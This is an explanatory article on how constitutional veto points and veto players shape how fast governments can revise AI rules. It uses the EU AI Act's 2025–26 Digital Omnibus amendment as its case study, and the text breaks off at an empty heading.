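# How constitutional veto points shape a country's ability to revise AI rules

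## What veto points are and how an AI rule can be changed

A veto point is a stage in making or changing a law at which someone can stop it, such as a committee vote, a vote in a second chamber, a president's signature or a referendum. Countries differ in how many of these stages they have, and political scientists use the difference to explain why some governments rewrite their laws often and others hardly at all. Montesquieu and James Madison made the basic argument in the eighteenth century, in defence of dividing power. It now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have begun to pass binding rules for AI systems, and those systems change within months. A rule that fits this year's models may fit next year's badly, and how soon a country can revise it depends partly on how many people have to agree.

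Some AI rules are much easier to change than others, as two early examples show. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 imposed reporting duties and gave federal agencies a list of tasks. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 with a signature. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was judged difficult to amend by Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, although it lets officials update certain key provisions by quicker routes.

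### Veto points and veto players

The political scientist Ellen Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, treated a law as the product of a chain of decisions by the cabinet, the parliament and sometimes the electorate. A veto point is a link in that chain where a proposal can fail. She used the idea to explain why similar health insurance reforms had different results in Sweden, France and Switzerland. In 1929 all three governments still only subsidised voluntary health insurance. Politicians in each country then proposed similar reforms, and doctors objected. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance and had put its hospital doctors on salary. France had national health insurance and controls on doctors' fees. Swiss reformers had still not got national health insurance through.

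The strength of the doctors does not explain this, since Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were the scarcest of the three and more than 90% of them belonged to a single association. Immergut argued that the Swedish cabinet had secure majorities in both houses of parliament, so its decisions stood and the doctors had nowhere further to take their case. French cabinets of the time had no stable majority, which made individual members of parliament worth lobbying, and Swiss opponents could force a referendum. On this account, a lobby's power depends mostly on the opportunities a constitution gives it to challenge a decision. If she is right, the same holds for AI companies. A developer that fails to persuade a British cabinet has few other places to try, while in Washington it can go on to lobby a committee, the other chamber of Congress and the president.

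In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis (1995) counted veto players, whereas Immergut had counted stages. A veto player is a person, chamber or party that must agree before a policy can change. The two counts can differ. Tsebelis mentioned a chair of the US Senate's armed services committee who blocked nominations and policies of two presidents in a row. The committee was a veto point, but Tsebelis left people like the chair out of his general comparison because their power came from one person's position on one subject.

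In a parliamentary system, the government needs parliament's support to stay in office, and the veto players are parties. Britain has one veto player under a single-party government. The House of Lords can delay a bill, but the Commons can ultimately overrule it, so Tsebelis did not count the Lords. Under a coalition, every partner is a veto player, even one whose votes the government doesn't need, because a partner that loses on something important can leave the government.

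In a presidential system the main players are institutions. A US law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a presidential veto. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argued that these remain three separate players even when one party controls them all, because American parties are too undisciplined to act as one, though their positions are closer than usual.

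The EU fits neither type. Its laws need the agreement of the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, and the directly elected European Parliament. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, counted the Commission, the EU's executive, as a third veto player most of the time. The voting rules he described have since changed, but the three institutions are the same. How the Council votes greatly affects how easily the EU can pass laws. Until the Single European Act took effect in 1987, governments in practice decided unanimously, so each was a veto player. Qualified-majority voting made them one collective player, and within five years they had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market.

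### A worked example

Suppose a country has an AI safety rule whose strictness everyone can rate on a scale from 0 to 10. The current rule, the status quo, is at 3. Each veto player has an ideal point on the scale and accepts any change that would move the rule closer to that point.

In an example with the status quo at 3, two veto players have ideal points at 5 and 8. The first is 2 points from the status quo, so it prefers any change between 3 and 7. The second is 5 points away, so it prefers any change above 3, up to the top of the scale. Both accept the changes between 3 and 7. This overlap is the win set, which contains all the changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

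A third player, at 4, accepts only rules between 3 and 5, so the win set shrinks to that range. A fourth player, at 2, already finds the rule too strict and accepts only rules between 1 and 3. No change satisfies all four, so the rule stays at 3, although three of them would like it stricter.

An extra veto player can only shrink the win set or leave it unchanged. If the third player had stood at 6, it would have accepted everything between 3 and 9, and the win set of the first two would have stayed the same. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" because its position lies between those of the others. The distance between the outermost players therefore matters as much as the number of players. If their ideals run from 2 to 8, no status quo within that range can be changed, because any move takes it further from one of the outermost players.

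Suppose AI then improves. The rule's text stays the same, but it now protects people only as well as a rule at 1 did before, so the status quo has moved from 3 to 1 without a vote. All four players want something stricter. The player at 2 accepts anything between 1 and 3, and the other three also accept everything in that range. The four can therefore agree again, but only on a rule between 1 and 3.

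While protection slid from 3 to 2, the four players could not agree on a change, because the status quo still lay between their outermost ideals. Once a deal becomes possible, the most lenient player will accept nothing above twice its own ideal minus the status quo, which here is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The four could agree on a level above the original 3 only if protection first fell below 1. Within these limits, the outcome depends heavily on who writes the proposal, the player Tsebelis calls the agenda setter. The new rule will be just under 3 if the player at 8 writes it, and 2 if the player at 2 does.

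In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use "policy drift" to mean a change in a policy's results that happens because nobody updated its rules, and they find it throughout American politics. The formal model in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* includes new technology among the causes of such change, and its picture of legislative politics is very different from the classic one of gridlock.

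Real negotiations are more complicated than the example. A player who measures strictness by what the rule costs companies will see no slide and keep refusing. Growing capabilities may also change players' positions. If the player at 2 had moved to 4, the others could have tightened the rule at once. Bills usually cover several issues, so a player can give way on one in return for another. And a chamber of 435 members has no single ideal point. Tsebelis showed that the less united a chamber is, the more room remains for change, which in his view helps to explain why President Clinton's health plan failed while smaller changes remained possible. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, listed three difficulties in applying the theory, which also affect statistical tests of it: deciding who the veto players are, whether they count equally, and what each of them wants.

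### The layers of rules

A country's AI rules exist in layers, each with its own set of people who can block a change. The table lists the layers from hardest to easiest to change.

| Layer | Who can block a change | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A minority large enough to deny a supermajority; in some countries also the regions or the voters | None, but it fixes who can change everything below |
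| Statute | Every veto player in the legislative process; in some countries a constitutional court | The text of the EU's AI Act |
| Delegated rule | The executive body that holds the power; the legislature, if it kept a right to object; the courts | Delegated acts under the AI Act |
| Technical standard or code | The experts and firms that draft it; the public body that endorses it | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
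| Guidance | The body that issues it | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST |

Belgium shows how hard the top layer can be to change. Constitutional reform there requires two-thirds of each chamber, and Tsebelis noted that the country had an incomplete constitution for a long time as a result. In the bottom layer, NIST calls its framework a "living document" and numbered the first edition 1.0, but nobody has to follow it. Executive orders don't fit neatly into the table. Biden's order bound federal agencies much as a delegated rule would, but a president could cancel it alone.

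A lower layer cannot overrule a higher one. An agency can change a number in a statute only if the statute gives it that power, and granting the power requires agreement from the same legislators who would have to agree on an amendment. Their best chance to grant it is when they first pass the law. Tsebelis gave the example of interest rates. The United States has too many veto players to adjust them in time, so politicians left the decision to an independent central bank that votes by simple majority. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) used a formal model to show that agency discretion, combined with supermajority rules in the legislature, can offset much of the harm from drift, though each is widely criticized on its own.

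A drawback of delegation is that a legislature too divided to change a statute is usually too divided to overrule the agency as well. For this reason, Tsebelis expected officials and judges to act more independently in countries with many veto players. Delegating the power to update a rule also doesn't settle when to use it. Kolt and colleagues observed that none of the AI frameworks they compared specifies what kind of information should prompt a change. They did not consider this necessarily a flaw, since rules written to cover every contingency tend to fail in a complex system.

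### Legitimacy and revision time

The quicker routes involve fewer people, which may weaken a rule's legitimacy, meaning the grounds on which people accept it. Political scientists distinguish three kinds. Input legitimacy comes from who decided the rule, for instance an elected parliament. Throughput legitimacy comes from the process, if the deciders held hearings, published their reasons and answered objections. Output legitimacy comes from the result, if the rule prevents harm without imposing too great a burden.

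Moving a decision from parliament to an agency usually means some loss on the first ground. The agency can make up for part of that loss on the second ground by consulting widely, and on the third if the updated rule works better. Staying with the slow route also has a drawback, because the law can drift until it no longer does what elected members passed it to do. Callander and Krehbiel warn that such drift, if nobody attends to it, can badly erode government's performance as a representative institution.

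Tsebelis pointed out that whether people want a political system that can change quickly depends on whether they like the status quo. The veto points that delay a needed tightening of an AI rule will also protect a good rule from companies that want to get rid of it.

Revision time is the time from the formal proposal of a change, by someone with the power to propose it, to the day the change becomes law. It excludes the months officials spent drafting the proposal, the years when nobody thought a proposal was worth the trouble, and any extra time companies get to comply after enactment. Proposals that fail have no revision time, so counting only successful ones makes a gridlocked country look faster than it is.

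Whether a rule change takes too long depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled had broken into a better-defended network in every run they completed, although that network had no deliberately planted way in.

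### The common test: changing a compute threshold

Political systems can be compared by asking who would have to agree, and how long it would take, to change the threshold that decides which AI models a safety rule covers. Many AI laws use a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Models above the threshold fall under stricter rules. The EU's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

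The test is useful because the change involves only one number in one clause. Drafting it takes little time, so most of any delay comes from the institutions. A more ambitious revision, such as replacing the number with an assessment of what a model can do, would probably take longer.

Legislators are worried about capability, but they chose compute as a proxy because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Kolt and colleagues explain that more computation, more data and larger models reduce a model's training error along a fairly regular curve, but the curve does not show which tasks the model will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a similar structure to its predecessors and was simply larger, yet in 2020 it turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples.

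Newer models also gain abilities from the computation they use while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model got further in simulated attacks the more text the testers let it process, up to the limit they had set. A later version of the same model completed the April simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version, and solved a second simulation that the first version had failed to solve. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new model release. A threshold based on training compute would most likely have classified both versions the same way.

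A fixed computation threshold can become stricter or looser than the legislators intended. Between 2010 and 2024, the computation used to train AI models grew on average four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and a threshold set to cover a handful of the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, computation becomes more efficient, so developers can reach a worrying ability while staying under the threshold. A different player holds the decisive veto depending on whether the rule has become too strict or too loose. In the earlier example, the four players have ideals at 2, 4, 5 and 8. If ordinary models crossing the threshold push the rule's real strictness up to 9, all four want to loosen it. But the player at 8 accepts nothing below 7, so the rule can come down only to somewhere between 7 and 9.

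## What studies of many countries found about veto points and the pace of law-making

Veto player theory predicts that governments will change fewer laws, and take longer over each, when more players have to agree and when those players' preferences are further apart. The main tests of this prediction against legislative records cover labour, welfare, tax and economic policy in Western Europe. None of them covers technology regulation as a separate field. The closest example to an AI rule in the data is EU product law on goods such as toys and lawnmowers.

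The number of veto players is the easiest thing to measure, since in a parliamentary country it is roughly the number of parties in government. Tsebelis gave it less weight than ideological distance, because a party whose views fall between those of the others adds no obstacle of its own. A coalition of four like-minded parties should therefore pass more laws than two parties that disagree about nearly everything. His theory also includes cohesion, meaning how far the members of a party or chamber agree among themselves, but West and Lee (2014) point out in *Veto Players Revisited* that models of this kind generally treat a party as if it were one person.

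### Reforms in national parliaments

Immergut compared health reforms in three countries, one of which, France, changed its constitution during the period studied. Under the Fourth Republic, doctors and pharmacists held 5.8% of the seats in parliament, spread over several parties whose support governments needed, and no party dared to introduce a bill controlling doctors' fees. The 1958 constitution let the government legislate by decree, and within two years de Gaulle's ministers had reorganised the hospitals and imposed fee controls without parliamentary debate. Absolute majorities in both chambers then proposed their own laws, but the government refused to reconsider. Doctors objected as strongly as before, but they could no longer block decisions in parliament. De Gaulle's unusual authority may also explain the change, and three countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

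Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) covered 75 significant laws on working time and working conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer of these laws. When Tsebelis split the governments by type, the effect remained statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. The sample averaged only five laws per country, so the theory may not hold for the other types, or the sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

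*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) tries to explain how many social, labour, tax and economic reforms a country makes in a year. Research assistants read over 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, and recorded about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Countries averaged just under 18 reforms a year, with yearly totals ranging from 1 to 52. The study measured the ideological distance between governing parties by scoring each party's election manifestos on a left–right scale and taking the gap between the two outermost parties in government.

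Across all governments, the distance between the governing parties' positions made no detectable difference. In minimal winning cabinets, however, the expected number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to about 14 when they were as far apart as any in the sample. A plausible explanation is that an oversized coalition can lose a partner and still pass a bill, while a minority government needs votes from outside, so in both cases the governing parties are not the same as the parties that can block a bill. The finding supports the core of the theory but counts against Tsebelis's working rule that every governing party is a veto player.

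Other factors in the same data had effects about as large. Governments made roughly a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank. They also made more when their policy positions were far from their predecessors', and about a fifth fewer in election years. If a serious AI incident affected governments the way a recession does, it could offset much of the delay that a divided coalition causes.

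This design reveals little about constitutions, however, because Angelova and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything constant, including the powers of its second chamber. They also left institutional vetoes out of the main analysis, because a chamber can often block only some bills. Germany's upper house, for example, objected to the first two bills of the Hartz labour reforms in November 2002, but the lower house could overrule it on one of them. The estimate therefore describes what happens when a coalition becomes more divided. It does not show what an extra chamber does, or how a country with an American or South Korean style of presidency would compare. And parties that are far apart on taxes and pensions may agree about AI, or the reverse.

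Smaller studies have had mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) examined labour market reforms in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that a minister's party shaped the reforms only when the veto players held similar positions. Conley and Bekafigo's *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010) found that distance between veto players' positions had only a marginal negative effect on the number of significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000, and argued that Irish party politics conflicts with basic assumptions of veto player theory. A study of whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions found no support for the theory.

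### How long EU laws take

A count of reforms shows how much a government changes, but not how long each change takes. Researchers can measure that time directly for the EU because its records give the date of each proposal and decision.

Golub (1999), in *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, followed 1,262 directives that the European Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. Directives are EU laws that member states must write into their national law. By the end of 1996, the EU had adopted 1,006 of them, 135 were still pending and the Commission had withdrawn 121. Golub used event history analysis, which keeps pending proposals in the sample by counting one that has waited six years, for example, as taking at least six years.

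In the later 1970s, proposals that the Council could pass by qualified majority took 74% less time than proposals that needed unanimity. This contradicts the usual account, which Tsebelis shares, that governments in practice decided unanimously until 1987. The account rests on the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal deal of 1966 that let a country hold up decisions touching its vital interests. If the deal had worked that way, both kinds of proposal should have taken about equally long. A critic could say that the majority-vote proposals were easier. Golub replied that earlier researchers had ranked EU laws from 1958 to 1981 by importance and found many fundamental ones, but the ranking as he reports it does not separate laws by voting rule.

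Giving the European Parliament a larger role, by contrast, slowed law-making. Proposals took 147% longer under the cooperation procedure of 1987 than under the old procedure, in which Parliament only gave an opinion. They took 174% longer under codecision, which from 1993 let Parliament reject a law. The EU uses codecision, now called the ordinary legislative procedure, to amend the AI Act. Golub thought that these reforms had probably made EU law more democratic, but with enormous delays.

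The entry of Greece in 1981 and of Spain and Portugal in 1986 did not measurably slow the Council. Golub suggested that countries have to move towards the existing members' positions before they can join, which would fit the idea that the distance between members matters more than their number. *Time is of the essence*, a study of how long codecision takes, reviews later research and finds disagreement about enlargement but wider agreement that Parliament's involvement lengthens the process. Consulting outside groups, which is one way to make a rule more legitimate, also lengthens it.

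Golub also found that the time to adopt proposals varied widely while the voting rules stayed the same. The median fell from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 days for those made in 1978. From 1979 on, majority-vote proposals took 362% longer. He attributed the slowdown to Margaret Thatcher, who threatened to obstruct decisions until Britain got money back from the EU budget. But his variable marks every proposal from 1979 on, so it would also capture the effect of anything else that changed that year.

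König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, measured disagreement more directly. He studied over 9,000 proposals for binding EU legislation from 1984 to 1999 and used the manifestos of governing parties to estimate how far apart the member states stood in each policy area. Proposals on agriculture, trade and the internal market took longer when governments were further apart. Majority voting shortened the process greatly, and Parliament's participation lengthened it modestly. Parliament's milder effect may come from the sample, since more than half the proposals concerned farming or trade and Parliament shared power over fewer than one in five. The two researchers later argued about methods, but König (2008) noted that voting rules and Parliament's role were significant in both lines of work.

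The European Parliament and the Council now settle most laws in trilogues, closed negotiations between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Toshkov and Rasmussen (2012), in *Time to Decide*, examined laws proposed in the two parliamentary terms between 1999 and 2009. On politically prominent laws, first readings that ended in a trilogue deal lasted longer than those of similar laws that went on to later stages. The deals excluded some participants but left the others more time to debate the substance, contrary to critics' suspicion that such deals rush the debate.

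In the latest averages from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), laws that passed at first reading in the 2019–24 term took 17 months, against 18 in the term before. Laws that needed a second reading took 39 months in both terms, and none went to a third. These averages leave out proposals that never passed and combine very different kinds of law. *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), from the same service, reports that 118 of 415 laws in the 2019–24 term passed without a trilogue, compared with 28 of 401 in the previous term, partly because the EU used its urgent procedure more often. Those quick cases lower the average, so a law that needed negotiation probably took longer than 17 months.

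Even the average law-making procedure is slow compared with AI development. If the computation used in training keeps growing at its 2010 to 2024 pace, the largest training runs will grow seven- to tenfold during an ordinary first-reading procedure of seventeen months, and roughly 90- to 190-fold during a procedure that goes to second reading. Seventeen months might be adequate for a law on pensions. The duration studies count days and don't account for how fast the subject of the law is changing.

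The averages are also a poor guide to how long it would take to change a single clause. A proposal to change the AI Act's compute threshold could pass quickly if everyone agreed, or wait for years if the Commission packaged it with disputed changes. Most of the proposals in König's data took less than 150 days, and about 15% of those decided took more than a year. But among the post-1987 laws that Golub singled out as important, many took three or four years and some were still pending after six to eight. Neither König nor Golub separated amendments that change one number from entirely new laws. Both followed proposals to the Council, so their data leave out the quicker routes, in which officials update a rule under delegated powers.

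### What the counts miss

Much of the criticism concerns who counts as a veto player. Ganghof raised the problem before the larger data sets existed, and the results for minority and oversized governments later supported his criticism. One solution is to count the opposition parties that keep a minority government in power. Angelova and colleagues report that two researchers who did this got a much better fit. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, used 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 to argue that institutions with the same formal veto can differ a great deal in how far they constrain law-making, and built an index to measure these differences. Such changes make the theory more accurate but also more complicated, and they require researchers to learn how each country's parliament works.

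Another objection is that the counts give a small law the same weight as a large one. Angelova and colleagues entered each concrete measure separately, even inside a package, so one sentence about the Hartz laws yielded two reforms, a subsidy for hiring older workers and weaker protection against dismissing them. They argued that country experts, writing for investors and governments, had already left out the trivial measures. Golub refused to rank laws by importance. He asked whether it matters more to add a chemical to a list of controlled substances or to harmonise safety standards for toys, and pointed out that some laws turn out to be important only after courts interpret them. Adding a chemical to a list is similar to changing the compute threshold. Either change would take a line or two of text, and its effect would depend on what the new line covers.

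Informal vetoes are harder still to record, because people who expect to lose a vote often don't hold it. Immergut gives an example from Switzerland. In a 1949 referendum, voters rejected a law that included compulsory health insurance for people on low incomes, although one chamber of parliament had approved it unanimously and the other with only three votes against. In 1954 officials drafted another reform, which limited doctors' fees, but withdrew it when consultations showed that the interest groups were too divided. By 1961 they were designing a bill to avoid a referendum. A count of rejected laws would include only the first of these episodes.

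*Data Base and Sampling* describes a database of labour laws in 18 Western European countries that adds a random selection of failed bills to the ones that passed. This corrects for some of the bias that comes from studying only bills that passed, but it still leaves out bills that nobody introduced. Time to adoption can also reveal an informal veto, as it did in the comparison of voting rules in the 1970s. For proposals made after 1993, Golub found that majority voting had slowed by 91% and suspected that governments had gone back to waiting for everyone's consent, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Informal rules can also change without any change to legal texts. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) studies a 1974 Paris summit at which governments informally agreed to give up the Luxembourg Compromise.

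### Stable rules and investment

Some also defend slow revision because it can encourage investment. A company that lays telephone cables or builds a data centre takes many years to recover its money, so it will hesitate if it expects the government to change the rules after it has invested. A government that can change any rule alone can promise not to, but it can also break that promise. If several players must consent to a change, one of them will probably refuse, so companies can invest with the expectation that the rules will last. Economists call this credible commitment. The management scholar Witold Henisz built an index of how tightly a country's institutions constrain leaders who want to change policy, and Angelova and colleagues list him among the researchers who used veto players to explain investment. The argument also applies to safety, since a developer is more likely to buy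 costly testing equipment if it believes the rule requiring the tests will outlast the next election.

Several of the studies that Angelova and colleagues review, however, found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing levels of budget deficits and inflation, whether high or low. Firms benefit from a stable rule only if it was reasonable to begin with and remains so.

In a field that moves quickly, an unchanged law also gives less certainty than it seems to. A developer that expects the EU's threshold to stay at 10²⁵ FLOP can plan its next training run around it, but cannot know how long legislators will accept that threshold once it covers dozens of ordinary models. After years of deadlock, a correction may come suddenly and go further than several small ones would have. Legislators can instead give firms assurance about the procedure by fixing it in the statute,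 for instance by setting the dates on which an agency reviews the threshold and the largest change it may make. The agency can then move the threshold, but only the legislature can change the procedure, and doing so requires the agreement of the same veto players.

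## The EU's first amendment of its AI Act, 2025–2026

Averages for EU laws give only a rough idea of how long the AI Act takes to change, but the Act has now been amended once. The European Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and the EU's Official Journal published the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July 2026. Its short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a law that amends several existing laws at once.

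The omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI by a year or more. Companies that supply these systems will have to manage their risks, check the training data and arrange for human oversight. High-risk AI includes stand-alone systems for sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping the police, and AI safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. The omnibus also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed.

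### From proposal to published law

Under the ordinary legislative procedure, in principle only the Commission may propose EU laws. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and national ministers can ask it to propose one. The Commission can therefore keep a subject off the agenda, and it writes the text from which Parliament and the Council start. Parliament then adopts a position by a majority of the votes cast. The Council can turn that position into law by a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Council disagrees, the proposal goes to a second reading. Negotiators usually try to avoid a second reading by settling a text in trilogues before Parliament's first-reading vote.

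The Council and Parliament were both ready to negotiate within about four months. The talks failed once, on 28 April 2026, and succeeded on 7 May after a nine-hour session, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) explains that they also authorised a letter promising Parliament that the Council would approve the agreed text if Parliament adopted it at first reading. MEPs could then vote knowing that ministers would not reopen the deal.

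| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus | 0 |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position | 114 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, 569 to 45, and talks begin | 127 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | 169 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the deal, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions | 209 |
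| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves Parliament's text | 222 |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of both institutions sign the regulation | 231 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal | 247 |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force | 250 |

The final vote, announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), had 146 fewer votes in favour than the one in March. Abstentions don't count towards the majority, and the text would have passed even if every abstaining member had voted against it. The Council's approval was a formality. It took place at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

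The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and a footnote records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. Published accounts disagree about when the EU adopted it. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives 29 June, which matches the Council's decision, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from its research service, gives 29 May.

The revision therefore took 247 days to reach publication, or about eight months. The original AI Act took almost 39 months, from April 2021 to 12 July 2024, nearly five times as long. Much of that difference comes from the size of the task, since legislators were writing a general law on AI from scratch and added a chapter on general-purpose models along the way. A fairer comparison is the 17-month average for laws that pass at first reading. The omnibus took less than half that time, although its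 list of amendments to the Act has 43 points.

Nearly a third of the 247 days came after negotiators reached a deal, because two committees, the full Parliament and the Council still had to vote and the EU had to publish the text in 24 languages. The count also excludes preparation. The Commission was already collecting complaints about its digital rules in April 2025, seven months before its proposal.

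### Late standards and late authorities

The high-risk rules are written in general terms. A harmonised standard translates them into technical steps, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. Without standards, each company has to work out what a general duty such as human oversight requires, and the authorities may disagree.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for it. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and the Commission's extended deadline, August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

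National governments were late as well. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), mentions delays in naming the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that certify products. Some of these delays outlasted the amendment. In late November 2026, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new bans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

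Technical standards don't need a parliament's consent, but delays in writing them led the EU to amend the AI Act itself. A law that depends on standards can stay on schedule only if the standards bodies finish on time, and legislators have little control over how fast those bodies work.

### The deadline of 2 August 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards existed. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that, without a deal before June, this date would stand and companies counting on a delay would immediately face duties that many were not prepared for.

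Without a deal, the existing rule normally stays in place, but here a much stricter one would have applied from August. On the ten-point scale of strictness, two players with ideal points at 4 and 6 cannot agree to change a rule that stands at 5. If both know that the rule will jump to 8 on a fixed date, the player at 4 prefers anything between 0 and 8 to that outcome, and the player at 6 prefers anything between 4 and 8. They can therefore agree on any level between 4 and 8. The date written into the 2024 Act thus gave the negotiators a reason to settle that they would not have had in an ordinary amendment.

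According to Conventus Law (2026), all three institutions agreed on the delay and its latest dates by the start of the trilogue, but disputed how the AI Act should fit with existing product-safety law. Some governments and MEPs wanted to take whole groups of products out of the Act's high-risk rules and leave them to sector safety laws. Talks broke down over this proposal on 28 April. The compromise of 7 May did this only for machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

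The Commission's proposal did not cover machinery. Settling the dispute over products took most of the six weeks between Parliament's March vote and the deal, which held up the postponement. When someone tries to change one clause of the AI Act quickly, others are likely to use the opportunity to seek their own amendments.

The regulation entered into force six days before the deadline. At the same pace, a deal reached one week later would have missed it by a day. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August. The legislators chose the third day instead, citing the approaching deadline.

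### A floating start date or a fixed one

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that companies had enough support, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines, rather than simply setting a new deadline. Stand-alone systems would have had 6 months from that decision and AI in products 12 months. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would have started anyway on a final date.

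| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | Commission's proposal | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council dropped the floating date and kept the final dates. The Commission's decision could only have brought the rules forward, so the legislators chose the longest delay the proposal allowed. If the standards had been ready by December 2026, for example, the rules for stand-alone systems could have applied from June 2027. That was unlikely, since only one standard had been published by October, but the Commission could also have based its decision on its own guidelines.

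A fixed date is easier to plan for than the floating date, which might have given a company only six months' notice and left it to guess when the Commission would act. The proposal also let the Commission judge what counted as enough support, without listing the standards that had to exist first. Companies would have had a reason to lobby for a late decision, and those whose experts help to write the standards might have had less reason to hurry. The proposal's final dates would have limited that problem but not removed it.

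A fixed date does not move when circumstances change, which is why the EU needed an amendment in the first place. If the standards are late again, the rules for stand-alone systems will still start on 2 December 2027 unless legislators intervene. If another postponement took as long to pass as the first omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by the end of March 2027. The regulation requires the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time" but provides no fallback if it does not.

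Self-adjusting rules change when a specified event occurs, without a new vote. Someone has to declare that the event has occurred, and whoever does so gains power over when the rule changes. Legislators may have rejected the floating date because they were reluctant to give the Commission that power, although the same regulation gave it several new delegated powers, which Parliament or the Council can block. A compute threshold that rose each year with a published measure of training compute would leave less to anyone's judgment, so the rejection is weak evidence against such a threshold.

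### What the legislators added and refused

The two bans entered the omnibus after users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. One ban covers AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

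A supplier breaks the rules if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces the material and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A user breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the regulation, exclude, for example, cartoonish depictions and medical uses.

The ordinary procedure can respond quickly when a file is already open. The law containing the bans was published less than eight months after the Grok controversy. The Commission could not have added the bans by delegated act, because its delegated powers do not cover the Act's list of prohibited practices. Its regular review of that list could have led to a proposal, but Parliament and the Council would then have had to pass it through the same procedure.

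EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, nevertheless calls the bans rushed and argues that they belonged in the review. That would have allowed more time to test the wording, but it would probably have left the systems legal for longer.

Parliament and the Council also changed the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted to end suppliers' duty to register systems that they consider harmless but that are used in a high-risk area. The legislators kept the duty, but suppliers now have to publish less and no longer have to give their reasons for considering a system harmless. The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage training. The legislators kept a weaker duty on companies. Only the Commission could propose amendments, so it decided when to reopen the Act, but it had much less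 control over the result.

### Objections to the procedure

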